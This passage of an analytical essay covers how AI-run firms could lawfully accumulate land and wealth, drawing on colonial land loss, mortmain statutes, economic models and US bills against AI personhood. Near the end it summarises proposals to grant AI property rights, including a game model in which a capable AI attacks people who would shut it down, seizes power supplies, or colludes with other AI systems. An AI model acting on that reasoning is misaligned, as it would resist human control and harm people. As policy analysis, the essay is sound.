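That benefit depends on the bidders competing. Hadfield and Koh describe simulated markets in which separate pricing programs used by sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. Programs that buy could perhaps learn to keep their bids low in the same way, without an arrangement like the trust that Tanner's group used to shut out rivals at Heretaunga, but this is an inference from the research on sellers.

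### AI agents and the buyers of the past

The largest difference from earlier land buyers may be the cost of approaching owners. If one owner in 50 accepts an offer, a company has to approach about 50 owners to buy one parcel, and it also pays the legal costs of the sale.

| Buyer (illustrative) | Cost per approach | Cost of 50 approaches | Legal costs | Total per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
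| Human staff | $500 | $25,000 | $3,000 | $28,000 |
| AI agent | $5 | $250 | $3,000 | $3,250 |

To buy a $30,000 parcel, the human buyers would spend almost the land's full value on finding a seller, while the agent would spend about 11% of it. Small farms and small shares in heirs' property have had some protection because they were too much trouble to buy. Cheap agents would weaken that protection, although they would not reduce the cost of going to court for a partition sale.

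Buyers can also improve their chances by asking repeatedly. Suppose an owner has a 5% chance each year of a setback bad enough to make selling attractive. A buyer who asks once has a 5% chance of asking in such a year. If the years are independent, a buyer who asks every year for 20 years has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of doing so at least once. Nineteenth-century buyers could be patient too, and a land company could outlive the owners it dealt with, but keeping in touch with thousands of families for decades took clerks and offices. An AI agent could do it for the cost of sending the messages.

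Earlier buyers often knew a lot about the people they bought from. Fred Sutton, the Napier storekeeper, knew what Henare Tomoana owed because the debt was in his own books. An AI-run firm might learn as much about strangers from records of mortgages, unpaid taxes and deaths, wherever the law made those records available. But it would lack the threat of gaol, which Henare's creditors could use against him, and the threat of a mob, which white buyers in the American South could sometimes rely on.

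An agent could also bargain faster than a person, negotiating with a thousand owners in a day, but it would still have to wait for notaries and county offices. A county that records 20 deeds a day would limit how fast land could change hands, however quickly the parties agreed.

People today also have political power that most of the earlier owners lacked. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for much of the period in which Black farmers lost their land. Many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924, and even those who were could not outvote the settlers who wanted their reservations. Māori men could vote, and from 1867 Māori had four seats in parliament, but settlers held the rest. If AI-run firms began buying homes and farms, the people affected could be a majority of voters and could change the rules on tax, debt and ownership while the buying continued.

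People also own the firms, directly or through pension funds. A family that sold its land to an AI-run firm might hold a few of the firm's shares and receive part of the profit, whereas the Heretaunga owners had no stake in Tanner's group. How much this helps depends on who holds the shares. A family with $2,000 in a pension fund would get back very little of what a $300,000 farm had earned.

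## How small transfers add up

Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss of 65%. Spread over 47 years, that is only about 2.2% of the remaining land each year. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* gives the same acreage totals.

To find this rate, let *k* be the fraction of its land that a group loses each year. After *t* years it still has (1 − *k*)ᵗ of its original land. Setting (1 − *k*)⁴⁷ equal to 48/138 gives a *k* of about 0.022, or 2.2% a year, which halves the land in about 31 years. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* gives a lower loss, "more than 86 million acres". A loss of exactly 86 million acres would mean a rate of 2.1%, which halves the land in about 33 years, so the choice of figure makes little difference.

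The actual losses were far less steady than this. The government opened surplus land in large blocks, and it issued most fee patents in a few years after 1916. The rate also depended on the law. If Native owners had kept losing 2.2% of their land a year after 1934, they would have had less than 12 million acres by 1997. Instead, Congress ended allotment, and their holdings rose to nearly 56 million acres.

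### Return flow

A constant rate of loss assumes that nothing comes back. A slightly fuller model lets assets move in both directions between AI-run firms and everyone else. It needs three quantities:

- *H* is the share of all assets held outside AI-run firms, which therefore hold 1 − *H*.
- *a* is the fraction of *H* that AI-run firms buy each year.
- *b* is the return flow, the fraction of the firms' assets that goes back to other owners each year.

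The speed at which *H* changes is then

d*H*/d*t* = −*aH* + *b*(1 − *H*).

The first term is what the firms buy, and the second is what returns to people. *H* stops changing when the two are equal, at *H* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose owners sell 5% of their assets each year and AI-run firms buy a fifth of what they sell, so *a* is 1%. The table starts with all assets outside AI-run firms and shows how much is still outside them later.

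| Return flow *b* (illustrative) | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.25% a year | 79% | 63% | 43% | 20% |
| 1% a year | 80% | 68% | 57% | 50% |

With no return flow, half the assets pass to AI-run firms in 69 years. But the three cases are almost identical for the first 25 years, so a government could not tell from ownership figures for that period whether other owners would eventually keep half of all assets or none.

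Slowing the purchases only delays the loss if no assets flow back to people. Halving *a* to 0.5% would double the time it takes people to lose half their assets, to 139 years, but *H* would still fall towards zero. With a return flow of 0.25%, the same change would raise people's final share from 20% to 33%.

### Owners who die and owners who don't

Return flow could be low because companies have fewer reasons to sell than people do. When a homeowner dies, the heirs may sell because they live elsewhere or want the money. A divorcing couple may have to sell a house to divide its value, and a farmer who falls ill may sell land they can no longer work. A company never has to sell because of old age, and it can keep an orchard through any number of changes in its directors and shareholders. Companies do sometimes fail, and some sell land to pay debts or please investors.

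This difference alone can change who owns most of the assets. Suppose again that people sell 5% of what they own each year, and that AI-run firms buy a fifth of everything sold while people buy the rest.

| How much AI-run firms sell each year (illustrative) | Average time they keep an asset | Return flow *b* | Final share outside AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 4% | 80% |
| 1.25% | 80 years | 1% | 50% |
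| 0.31% | 320 years | 0.25% | 20% |

If the firms make a fifth of all purchases and sell as often as people do, they end up with a fifth of the assets. If they keep each asset four times as long as people do, they end up with half, even though they never make more than a fifth of the purchases. A regulator who looked only at their share of purchases would miss the difference.

The history of trust land gives a rough idea of how small a real return flow can be. Trust land grew by about 8 million acres between 1934 and 1997, or about 0.14% a year of the 90 million acres lost under allotment. Even that rate may be too high, since Native people may have owned some of the land before it went into trust.

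### Bad prices and fair ones

The flow model tracks who holds the assets but not the price paid for them. If a family sells a $300,000 farm to an AI-run firm for $300,000, *H* falls because the firm now holds the farm, but the family is as wealthy as before. If the family sells the farm for $261,000, it also loses 13% of the farm's value.

In Project Deal, Anthropic found a gap of about 13% between what stronger and weaker models got for the same goods. If people faced that disadvantage on everything they traded, and traded 5% of their wealth each year, they would lose 0.13 × 0.05, or 0.65%, of their wealth a year. After 50 years they would have 28% less than if they had traded at fair prices.

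The result depends directly on the size of the gap, which nobody has measured for land or houses. The gap can be larger when a strong agent meets a weak one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the average price was $24.18 when a strong agent sold to a weak one and $18.63 when both were strong. If that gap of about 30% held for all assets, people who traded 5% of their wealth each year would lose 1.5% of it a year. But most people trade less than that. A couple who keep one house for 40 years face the disadvantage only when they buy and sell it.

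Sales at bad prices and sales at fair prices also call for different remedies. A valuation or a better agent could protect a seller from a bad price, but neither would stop assets from moving to AI-run firms at fair prices.

### The yard-sale model

Wealth can concentrate even if neither side has an advantage in bargaining. In the yard-sale model, two people trade and a fair coin flip determines which one gains at the other's expense. The amount at stake is a fraction *f* of what the poorer one owns.

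*An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014) traces such models to work by Angle in 1986, and the name to a popular article by Hayes in 2002. Hayes compared two rules. Under the first, the loser pays a fraction of their own wealth. Hayes called this "theft and fraud" because a rich person would risk far more than a poor one in any trade between them, and so would refuse to take part. The second rule bases the stake on the poorer person's wealth, which removes that objection because both sides risk the same amount of money.

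Chakraborti, in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy*, simulated an early version. In each trade, two traders each put in as much money as the poorer one had, and a random draw divided the pot between them. The 1,000 traders had 1,000 units of money in total. After 15 million trades, more than 99% had nothing.

Suppose someone with $10,000 trades twice with a much richer firm and stakes 20% of their wealth each time. A win and a loss, in either order, leave them with $10,000 × 1.2 × 0.8, or $9,600. Two wins leave $14,400 and two losses leave $6,400. These four equally likely results average $10,000, but three of them leave the person worse off.

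Logarithms make it possible to add up the effect of many trades. A win changes the logarithm of the poorer person's wealth by ln(1 + *f*) and a loss changes it by ln(1 − *f*), so the average change is

½ ln(1 + *f*) + ½ ln(1 − *f*) = ½ ln(1 − *f*²).

This is negative for any stake above zero. When *f* is 20%, someone who wins 50 trades and loses 50 goes from $10,000 to about $1,300. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) explains that the richer party stakes a smaller fraction of what it owns and can therefore withstand losing more often.

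Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof that one trader ends up with everything. They add up the squares of the traders' shares of total wealth. The sum is small when wealth is spread out and reaches 1 when one trader owns it all. If two traders stake an amount *w* on a fair coin, the sum rises by 2*w*² on average. Since the sum can't exceed 1, the stakes must eventually shrink to nothing, which happens only if all but one of the traders have almost nothing left to stake. With a fair coin, each trader's chance of being the final owner equals their starting share, so a firm that starts with 30% of the wealth has a 30% chance of getting all of it.

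Wealth can concentrate even when trades favour the poorer side. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel (2012), in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks*, give a formula for how often the poorer trader must win to prevent this. If each trade stakes 20% of the poorer trader's wealth, that trader must win just over 55% of the time. At 52%, the poorer trader gains 0.8% per trade on average, yet wealth still concentrates because a few long winning streaks raise the average while most poorer traders lose wealth.

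Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel also limited each trader to a fixed set of neighbours. Many traders then became locally rich while their neighbours had almost nothing, and adding connections reduced the number of rich traders. Cheap AI agents might remove some of the separation that has kept many land markets local, although the model is too simple to show how much.

Börgers and Greengard show that nobody can end up with everything if a tax takes any fixed fraction of everyone's wealth each round and shares it out equally. The tax works much like the return flow *b*. But a small tax gives only a small guarantee. A tax of 1% per round ensures that each trader has at least 1% of the average holding, which still allows enormous inequality.

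Someone who buys a house for what it is worth has not made a bet, so *f* in the yard-sale model should measure only how far the price might be wrong, or how much the buyer might lose afterwards. A person who made one fair bet a year with 1% of their wealth would typically need almost 14,000 years to lose half of it, but only five years if they staked 50% each time. The model therefore applies much less to ordinary shopping than to a family that pledges its farm for a loan, especially if the lender has a thousand such loans and can afford for many of them to go bad.

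### The cost of keeping a home

Rising property taxes can also put owners under pressure to sell, even if they have made no trades. Suppose a family has a $300,000 home, a fixed income of $60,000 a year, and a 1.5% property tax. The first bill is $4,500, or 7.5% of its income. If the home's value rises 8% a year, the bill after 20 years is $4,500 × 1.08²⁰, or about $21,000, which is 35% of the family's income.

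This example uses harsh assumptions. If the family's income also rose by 3% a year, the tax would take 19% of it. If income stayed flat but the home's value rose by 4% a year instead of 8%, the tax would take 16%. The county might also lower its tax rate as values rose.

The family is much better off than Tsomah, the Kiowa woman who sold her allotment when she could not pay the tax on it. Their home is worth about $1.4 million after 20 years, so selling it would make them rich. But they would have to leave a place they wanted to keep, and a similar home nearby would probably cost just as much.

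If a company rents out the house next door for 5% of the home's value a year, the tax takes 30% of the rent in the first year. It still takes 30% after 20 years, as long as rents rise in line with home values. The company's income, unlike the family's, grows with the price of the house, so the company does not face the same squeeze. If AI-run firms bid up home prices in a neighbourhood, they would raise the tax bills of owners who had refused to sell to them.

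### Growth, reinvestment and shares

Most of these models treat wealth as a fixed quantity that people pass around, but economies also create new assets. Let *g* be the yearly growth in total assets, and let *c* be the share of new assets that starts out with owners other than AI-run firms. In the flow model, *H* then settles at

(*b* + *gc*)/(*a* + *b* + *g*).

Suppose AI-run firms buy 1% of other owners' assets each year, nothing comes back, and total assets grow by 3% a year. If other owners hold all new assets when they are created, their share of total assets, *H*, settles at 75%. If they hold half, it settles at 37.5%, and if they hold none, it falls to zero. Growth can therefore substitute for a return flow, provided that people own enough of the new assets.

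People's share of wealth can also fall while the amount they own grows. In the middle case, after a century other owners would hold less than 40% of all assets but more than seven times as much as they started with. This would be relative disempowerment with no absolute loss. They could still struggle to buy things whose supply does not grow, and land is the clearest example. New companies and buildings did not give the owners of Heretaunga any more land.

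Research on the yard-sale model reaches a similar conclusion. *Mean-field theory of an asset exchange model with economic growth* (2021) adds growth to the model, with a parameter, λ, for how unequally people share it. Growth prevents total concentration only when λ is below 1, which means that poorer traders get a larger share of the growth than their share of existing wealth. *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025) finds that improving the poorer trader's odds reduces inequality more than growth does.

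Another reply is that sellers can reinvest. A family that sells its farm for a fair price can buy another farm, or a house and some shares. This works for one family, but less well for a whole group. If AI-run firms buy a tenth of the farms in a district and never sell, the former owners cannot all buy farms there again without displacing other families. As a group, they must put the money into new assets, assets elsewhere or shares in the firms, or they may have to spend it. At Heretaunga, at least 44% of the price went to creditors, so the sellers could not reinvest that part.

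Finally, people own shares in the firms that do the buying, but ownership is very unequal. If everyone held an equal stake, the profits from the assets would return to everyone, whichever firm had the title. Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, says in the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the richest tenth hold 59%. If AI-run firms paid out their profits in proportion to wealth, the poorer half would get less than 3% of them. Barr also notes that wealth compounds when owners reinvest their returns, which is easier for households that do not need the income to live on.

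Companies also keep part of their profits. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) reports that US companies' undistributed earnings rose by 168% between early 2015 and early 2026, while dividends and interest rose by 52%. Long welcomes this because companies can spend the money on research and investment. Shareholders still benefit if the investments raise the value of their shares, but the company's managers, or its AI agents, decide what to buy.

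### Labour's share of income

People with few assets mostly have to buy them out of their pay. A household that earns $60,000 and spends $50,000 can put $10,000 a year into a house or shares. If its pay falls by a tenth and its spending stays the same, it can put in only $4,000, which is 60% less. A fall in pay could therefore reduce the return flow by a much larger percentage than it reduces income.

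Workers' share of income in the United States was around 63% for much of the late twentieth century, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by New York Federal Reserve economists at Liberty Street Economics. In the same series, it had fallen to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. By a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, so the difference between 52.8% and 49.6% does not represent a decline from one quarter to the next.

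AI probably explains little of this so far, as the decline began in the early 2000s. The New York Fed economists found that the drop since the pandemic followed much the same pattern as earlier recoveries, and that it came from changes within industries rather than a shift towards industries that employ fewer people. In November 2026 Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI. Still, the figures weaken one argument against *Gradual Disempowerment*, that labour's share had held at around 60% through a century of mechanisation. The share can evidently fall well below that before machines replace most workers.

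Some economists think the fall in labour's share of income has been exaggerated. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, calculate that capital gets 17% to 24% of gross income, and that labour's share is higher and steadier than in the official series. Long notes that much of the income not paid as wages goes to the government in taxes, or to homeowners, whom the national accounts credit with the rent their own homes would earn. econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, replies that an important decline remains after adjusting for measurement problems, and that it has continued through a period of low unemployment, when workers can normally demand more.

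In *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, Tabarrok (2026) accepts that labour's share has fallen but doubts that the fall shows a transfer from workers to owners. Total pay after inflation is higher than ever, and more productive machines may have raised both pay and profits. This is a strong argument about living standards but a weaker one about things in limited supply. If a family's pay rises by half while the money available to rival buyers doubles, the family can afford more food and clothes but may be outbid for land more often.

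Labour's share of income might also recover, even with very capable AI. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that a mild preference for things made or done by humans could be enough to keep it high. Machines can multiply, so their products become plentiful and each extra one is worth less, while the number of human workers is limited by the population. People could then keep buying homes, land and shares with their wages, though they would still need to find owners willing to sell.

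## Rules on who may own property

The most direct way to stop AI systems from accumulating land and homes would be to bar them from owning anything. At least four US states have passed laws with this effect, and legislators elsewhere have proposed more detailed bans. Older laws put similar restrictions on monasteries, moneylenders and farming corporations, and their history gives some idea of how buyers would respond. Some writers on AI would instead let AI systems own property, so that the systems had something to lose by attacking people.

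### Bills against AI ownership

State representative Thad Claggett introduced one of the most detailed bans, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, in September 2025. It covers any software or machine that can simulate human-like thinking, such as learning or problem solving. The bill would declare all such systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or becoming legal persons.

The property clause would bar AI systems from "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including land and bank accounts. Whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating an AI system would own anything it generated or managed. A separate clause would bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, and would void any such appointment.

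If an AI system caused harm, its owner or user would be responsible, and its developer might be too if the design was defective. Owners would have to supervise any system likely to affect people's welfare, property or safety. A parent company would keep its usual protection from a subsidiary's debts unless a claimant proved one of three kinds of abuse, such as deliberately leaving the subsidiary too poor to pay damages.

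The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1746* is nearly identical to Ohio's bill. The main difference is that it invites courts to pursue parent companies on those three grounds, while Ohio's bill starts by protecting them. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an official summary for Ohio legislators, points out that Ohio's bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. Missouri's bill has the same unused definition, so the two probably came from a common draft.

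Ohio's bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed no vote as of July 2026. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends in December. A Missouri committee approved that state's bill 9 to 0 in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), but the bill died when the session ended. Ungovr, a site that tracks state law, attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills to federal pressure on states not to regulate AI and to fears of losing nearly $900 million for rural broadband.

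Simpler laws have done better. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws against AI personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee's became law on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy, after its House passed it 93 to 2. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that a Senate committee then approved it. A Kentucky legislator announced another in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

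Software could own property only if the law treated it as a person, so a law that denies AI personhood also bars AI from owning property, even if it doesn't mention ownership. For now, such a law mostly confirms existing law, since AI systems are themselves somebody's property.

The sponsors had other worries. Tennessee's sponsor pointed to companies that had named AI systems as chief executives and to chatbots that had run for office, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. A Washington bill written in response to a city that had given a river legal rights also covered AI, weather and atmospheric gases.

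### The firm still holds the title

None of these laws would have stopped the farming company from buying its $1.2 million orchard, because they still let companies take title to whatever their agents buy. For example, the Tennessee bill as introduced, reproduced by LegiPlex, excludes AI from its definition of "person" but includes corporations.

| Clause in Ohio's bill | Effect on the orchard purchase |
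|---|---|
| AI cannot be a legal person | None, because the company is the buyer |
| AI cannot own property or hold title | None, because the company takes title |
| Property an AI system manages belongs to the person responsible for the system | Supports the company's claim to the orchard |
| AI cannot be an officer, director or manager | Depends on how courts read "manager" |
| Owners and users are liable for harm | None, if the agent dealt honestly with the seller |

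The third clause is also badly drafted for cases where one company develops a model and another deploys it. Andon Labs deployed Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, using a model that Anthropic developed. Read literally, the clause could make either company the owner of the shop's candles. A court would presumably decide that Andon Labs owns them because it paid for them, but then the clause adds nothing to ordinary property law.

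The fourth clause comes closest to dealing with control. It covers any "similar role" within a company, which might include an agent that chooses what to buy and how much to pay. But it only voids the appointment, so it would not affect a company that never formally appointed its agent to anything. A company could also name a human manager who approved whatever the agent proposed. If the agent proposed 1,000 offers in an eight-hour day, the manager would have about 29 seconds for each. Company law would have to determine whether that counts as running the company.

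Declaring AI nonsentient would not stop AI-run firms from acquiring property, because companies are not sentient either and can own as much land as they can pay for.

A stronger law could bar AI-run firms from buying certain assets, such as farmland or homes. Legislators would then have to define an AI-run firm. They would also have to stop these firms from buying through someone else, a problem English kings had with monasteries.

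### Monasteries and the dead hand

Medieval English lords made much of their money from their tenants' deaths. When a tenant died, the heir paid the lord a fee, which Magna Carta capped at £5 for a knight's holding. If the heir was a child, the lord could take the land's income until the child grew up. If there was no heir, the lord got the land back.

A monastery could not die, be a child or run out of heirs, so these payments stopped once it owned the land, and the land rarely came back on the market. If heirs would otherwise have succeeded every 25 years, a lord would lose £20 a century in inheritance fees alone on one knight's holding. Lawyers called this kind of ownership "mortmain", or dead hand.

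In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain prohibited transfers of land to religious bodies. If a monastery acquired land anyway, the land's lord had a year to seize it. If he did nothing, the lord above him could seize it, and so on up to the king. This left enforcement to people with a direct financial interest in it, which was probably the statute's best feature.

The Crown soon began granting exemptions for a fee, so in practice the ban worked partly as a tax. Monasteries also got around the ban, for example by suing a friendly landowner for land he wanted to give them. He would not defend the case, and the court would award the land to the monastery as if it had always been the owner. Parliament responded in 1285 by requiring a jury to check whether the monastery's claim was real.

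The more lasting method was the "use", an ancestor of the modern trust. A donor transferred land to several trusted people, who became its legal owners but held it for the monastery's benefit. The monks received the income without any religious body holding title. The group could also add new members before the old ones died, so the land never passed to an heir and the lord collected no inheritance dues. A statute of 1391, passed 112 years after the ban began, extended the ban to these arrangements and to guilds and towns.

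Monasteries still had enormous estates when Henry VIII closed them in the 1530s, but they had acquired much of this land before 1279, so the size of their estates is a poor measure of how well the statute worked. The licences cost money and the loopholes took effort, which must have discouraged some transfers. Later governments stopped objecting to owners that never die. Victorian company law gave ordinary trading companies the power to hold land, and Parliament abolished the last of the mortmain rules in 1960.

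An AI-run firm could easily copy the medieval use. If the law barred it from owning farmland, a human nominee could buy the farm with the firm's money and sign a contract giving the firm all the profits. A long lease would also give the firm control. Any ban would therefore need a rule like the 1391 statute from the start, covering benefit and control as well as title.

### Moneylenders in Punjab

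The British government of India tried a different kind of restriction in the Punjab Alienation of Land Act of 1900. Officials feared that farmers who were losing land to moneylenders might turn against British rule. The Act let officials list "agricultural tribes" for each district, whose members then needed official permission to sell land to anyone outside those tribes.

Under the Act, an outside lender could also take over a farmer's land and keep its produce for up to twenty years, but then had to return the land and cancel the debt. Courts could no longer order the sale of a listed farmer's land to pay a debt. These rules protected the seller more than they restricted the buyer, and similar protections could apply whoever the buyer was.

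Moneylenders responded by using nominees. The lender put up the money and took the crop, while a member of a listed tribe appeared on the deed as the buyer. The government did not pass a law cancelling such deals until 1938. The economist Guilhem Cassan compared census returns and found that some members of excluded castes also began reporting that they belonged to listed ones.

Prosperous farmers from the listed tribes also started lending to their neighbours. They had no need to pretend, because the Act left them free to buy a debtor's land. It probably made little difference to a farmer who lost his fields this way that the new owner was a fellow tribesman.

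Farmers kept borrowing too. Malcolm Darling, a British official in the province, estimated their total debt at about 900 million rupees in the early 1920s, and an official inquiry put it at about 1.35 billion by the end of the decade. Farmers still needed credit after the law had excluded the people who used to provide most of it. But the increase does not show that the Act failed, because part of it came from prosperity. Lenders would lend more against land that had risen in value.

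The Act also excluded many people who had never lent money. Landless labourers from low castes were not on the lists and could not buy land from those who were. A ban on AI-run firms might have a milder version of the same fault, though it would not sort people by birth. It could cover a cooperative of small farmers that used an AI agent to find and buy land, but it would not cover a billionaire with a large human staff.

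That billionaire would be the equivalent of the farmer turned moneylender. If the law excluded AI-run firms, investment funds with human managers could use the same software to find indebted owners and work out what to offer them, then have a person make the decision. Families would lose their land to these funds at much the same rate.

### Farming corporations in the United States

North Dakota voters banned corporate farming in 1932, when many farms were passing to lenders through foreclosure. Corporations that already owned farmland had ten years to sell it. A Minnesota hospital that owned land in the state challenged the law, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in Asbury Hospital v. Cass County (1945).

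A deadline for selling would do more than a limit on buying to keep AI-run firms from accumulating assets. Suppose the firms buy 1% of other owners' assets each year, as in the flow model above, and must sell each asset within ten years. They would then have to sell at least a tenth of their holdings each year. If people bought everything the firms sold, people would eventually own about 91% of all assets, compared with none if the firms never sold. The deadline would have no effect if the firms could sell to one another.

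The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down two later bans, South Dakota's in 2003 and Nebraska's in 2006. Both were in the state constitution. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against outsiders without a very good reason. In South Dakota, the judges found evidence that the drafters meant to keep out-of-state companies away. Nebraska exempted family corporations, but only if a family member lived on the farm or worked there every day, which favoured people already in Nebraska.

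States may still be able to restrict corporate buyers under both rulings. A law that treated local and out-of-state AI-run firms alike would be more likely to survive a court challenge. Its exemptions would also need careful drafting. Most American farm corporations are family businesses, so a ban that didn't exempt them would be hard to pass, but other buyers could imitate the form of any exempt business.

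Even a ban that many buyers evade can greatly slow accumulation. If nominees and exemptions let through a fifth of the purchases in the example above, AI-run firms would acquire 0.2% of other owners' assets a year instead of 1%. With no return flow, people would hold about 90% of all assets after 50 years, compared with 61% without the ban. But the ban would hurt some sellers, because an owner with a debt to settle would have fewer bidders. A shortage of bidders was part of the problem at Heretaunga.

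### The case for letting AI systems own property

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, takes nearly the opposite position from the Ohio bill. It proposes that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Salib and Goldstein are concerned about violence involving future systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals that conflict with ours.

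Under present law, a company can delete or retrain such a system whenever it likes. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. "Attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including people shutting an AI system down. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the people's.

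| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

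A right not to be deleted might help a little. In the model, when people exploit the AI and it obeys, this right raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000. But this works only for some payoffs. If the winner of a one-sided attack got 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would need more than 1,000 of that to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, so no split could satisfy both.

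Trade creates something new for both sides to share. In the model's trading game, each side gets a payoff of 3 from a completed exchange. Without enforceable contracts, each side would do better by taking the goods or the money and giving nothing back, so no one trades. Enforceable contracts let a cheated party sue, which removes the gain from cheating. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.

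Attacking can still be rational, because a side that expects an attack does better if it attacks too. Peace and war are therefore both stable outcomes. Contract rights make peace possible and give each side some evidence that the other prefers it.

The model also assumes that a later exchange is worth as much as an earlier one. Salib and Goldstein think that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the AI is very patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, an AI would do better to attack if it valued next year over about 20% less than this year. With one exchange a month, the limit is less than 1%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but a system that expected its developer to replace it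 within months might not be patient enough.

Adopting the proposal would mean repealing the personhood laws in the states that have them. The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws expires or requires legislators to reconsider it.

### What people would have left to trade

The argument holds only if people have something AI systems would trade for. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually become better than people at every task, but think trade could continue because of comparative advantage. Their example is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time.

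For the same reason, an AI system might hire people to maintain its computers. If it had a limited number of chips and wanted to use all of them to search for prime numbers, it would find fewer primes for every chip it used to control a repair robot. In return for the maintenance, it could give people a vaccine formula that took it little computing time to produce.

The outcome then depends on which resource the AI is short of. People do not need AI chips to live, so they could work for an AI that was short of chips. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people also need, would have reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. Land could produce the same conflict, since a field can hold crops or solar panels.

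*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that letting AI systems own property would help protect people's property, even if nobody wanted human labour. Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose wealth is about $1 trillion. The other 49 US states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. Assadi argues that they don't mainly because if one state could lose everything, nobody's property would be safe, and people would stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, because theirs could be taken next.

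This protection would hold even if people did no work and lived entirely off what they owned. Assadi also thinks property rights would encourage companies to build AI systems with better goals. If AI systems kept their own wages, a company could recover its training costs only from systems that wanted to repay it.

Assadi names three situations in which the argument would fail: one AI system becomes powerful enough to need no partners, AI systems become so good at acting together that they no longer need property law, or they agree on a rule that only AI can own things. Assadi puts the chance of runaway self-improvement, which could lead to the first situation, at 5–10%. The third seems harder to dismiss. White settlers took land from Native Americans for generations without losing confidence in their own titles, because everyone knew which group they belonged to.

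Assadi argues that forcing the Cherokee and other tribes west in the 1830s harmed the United States as well as the tribes, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of encouraging tribes to take up settled farming, so that they would need less land and the government could acquire most of it without harming them. But that policy would also have left the tribes with only a fraction of their land.

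### Losing property without theft

Neither argument covers property that people lose lawfully. When Thomas Tanner's group bought Heretaunga, other settlers had no reason to fear for their own farms, because the purchase relied on the same titles, debts and courts that protected them. When Tsomah sold her allotment to pay her tax and other debts, nobody else lost confidence in property. An AI system that feared being the next to lose its property would have good reason not to steal a farm, but no reason to refuse to buy one whose owner had to sell.

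The same problem affects people who live off their property. Suppose a household has no wages, owns $500,000 of assets that earn 4% a year, and spends $30,000 a year. In the first year it earns $20,000 and sells $10,000 of assets to cover the difference. Its income then falls, so it has to sell more the next year. After 28 years it has nothing left, although no one has taken anything from it.

Letting AI systems own property could make lawful accumulation worse in one respect. When an AI-run firm buys an orchard, the profit still goes to its shareholders, who are usually people. If an AI system bought the orchard for itself, title, benefit and control would all pass from people to the system. Like a monastery, the new owner would never die, and it might have little reason to sell.

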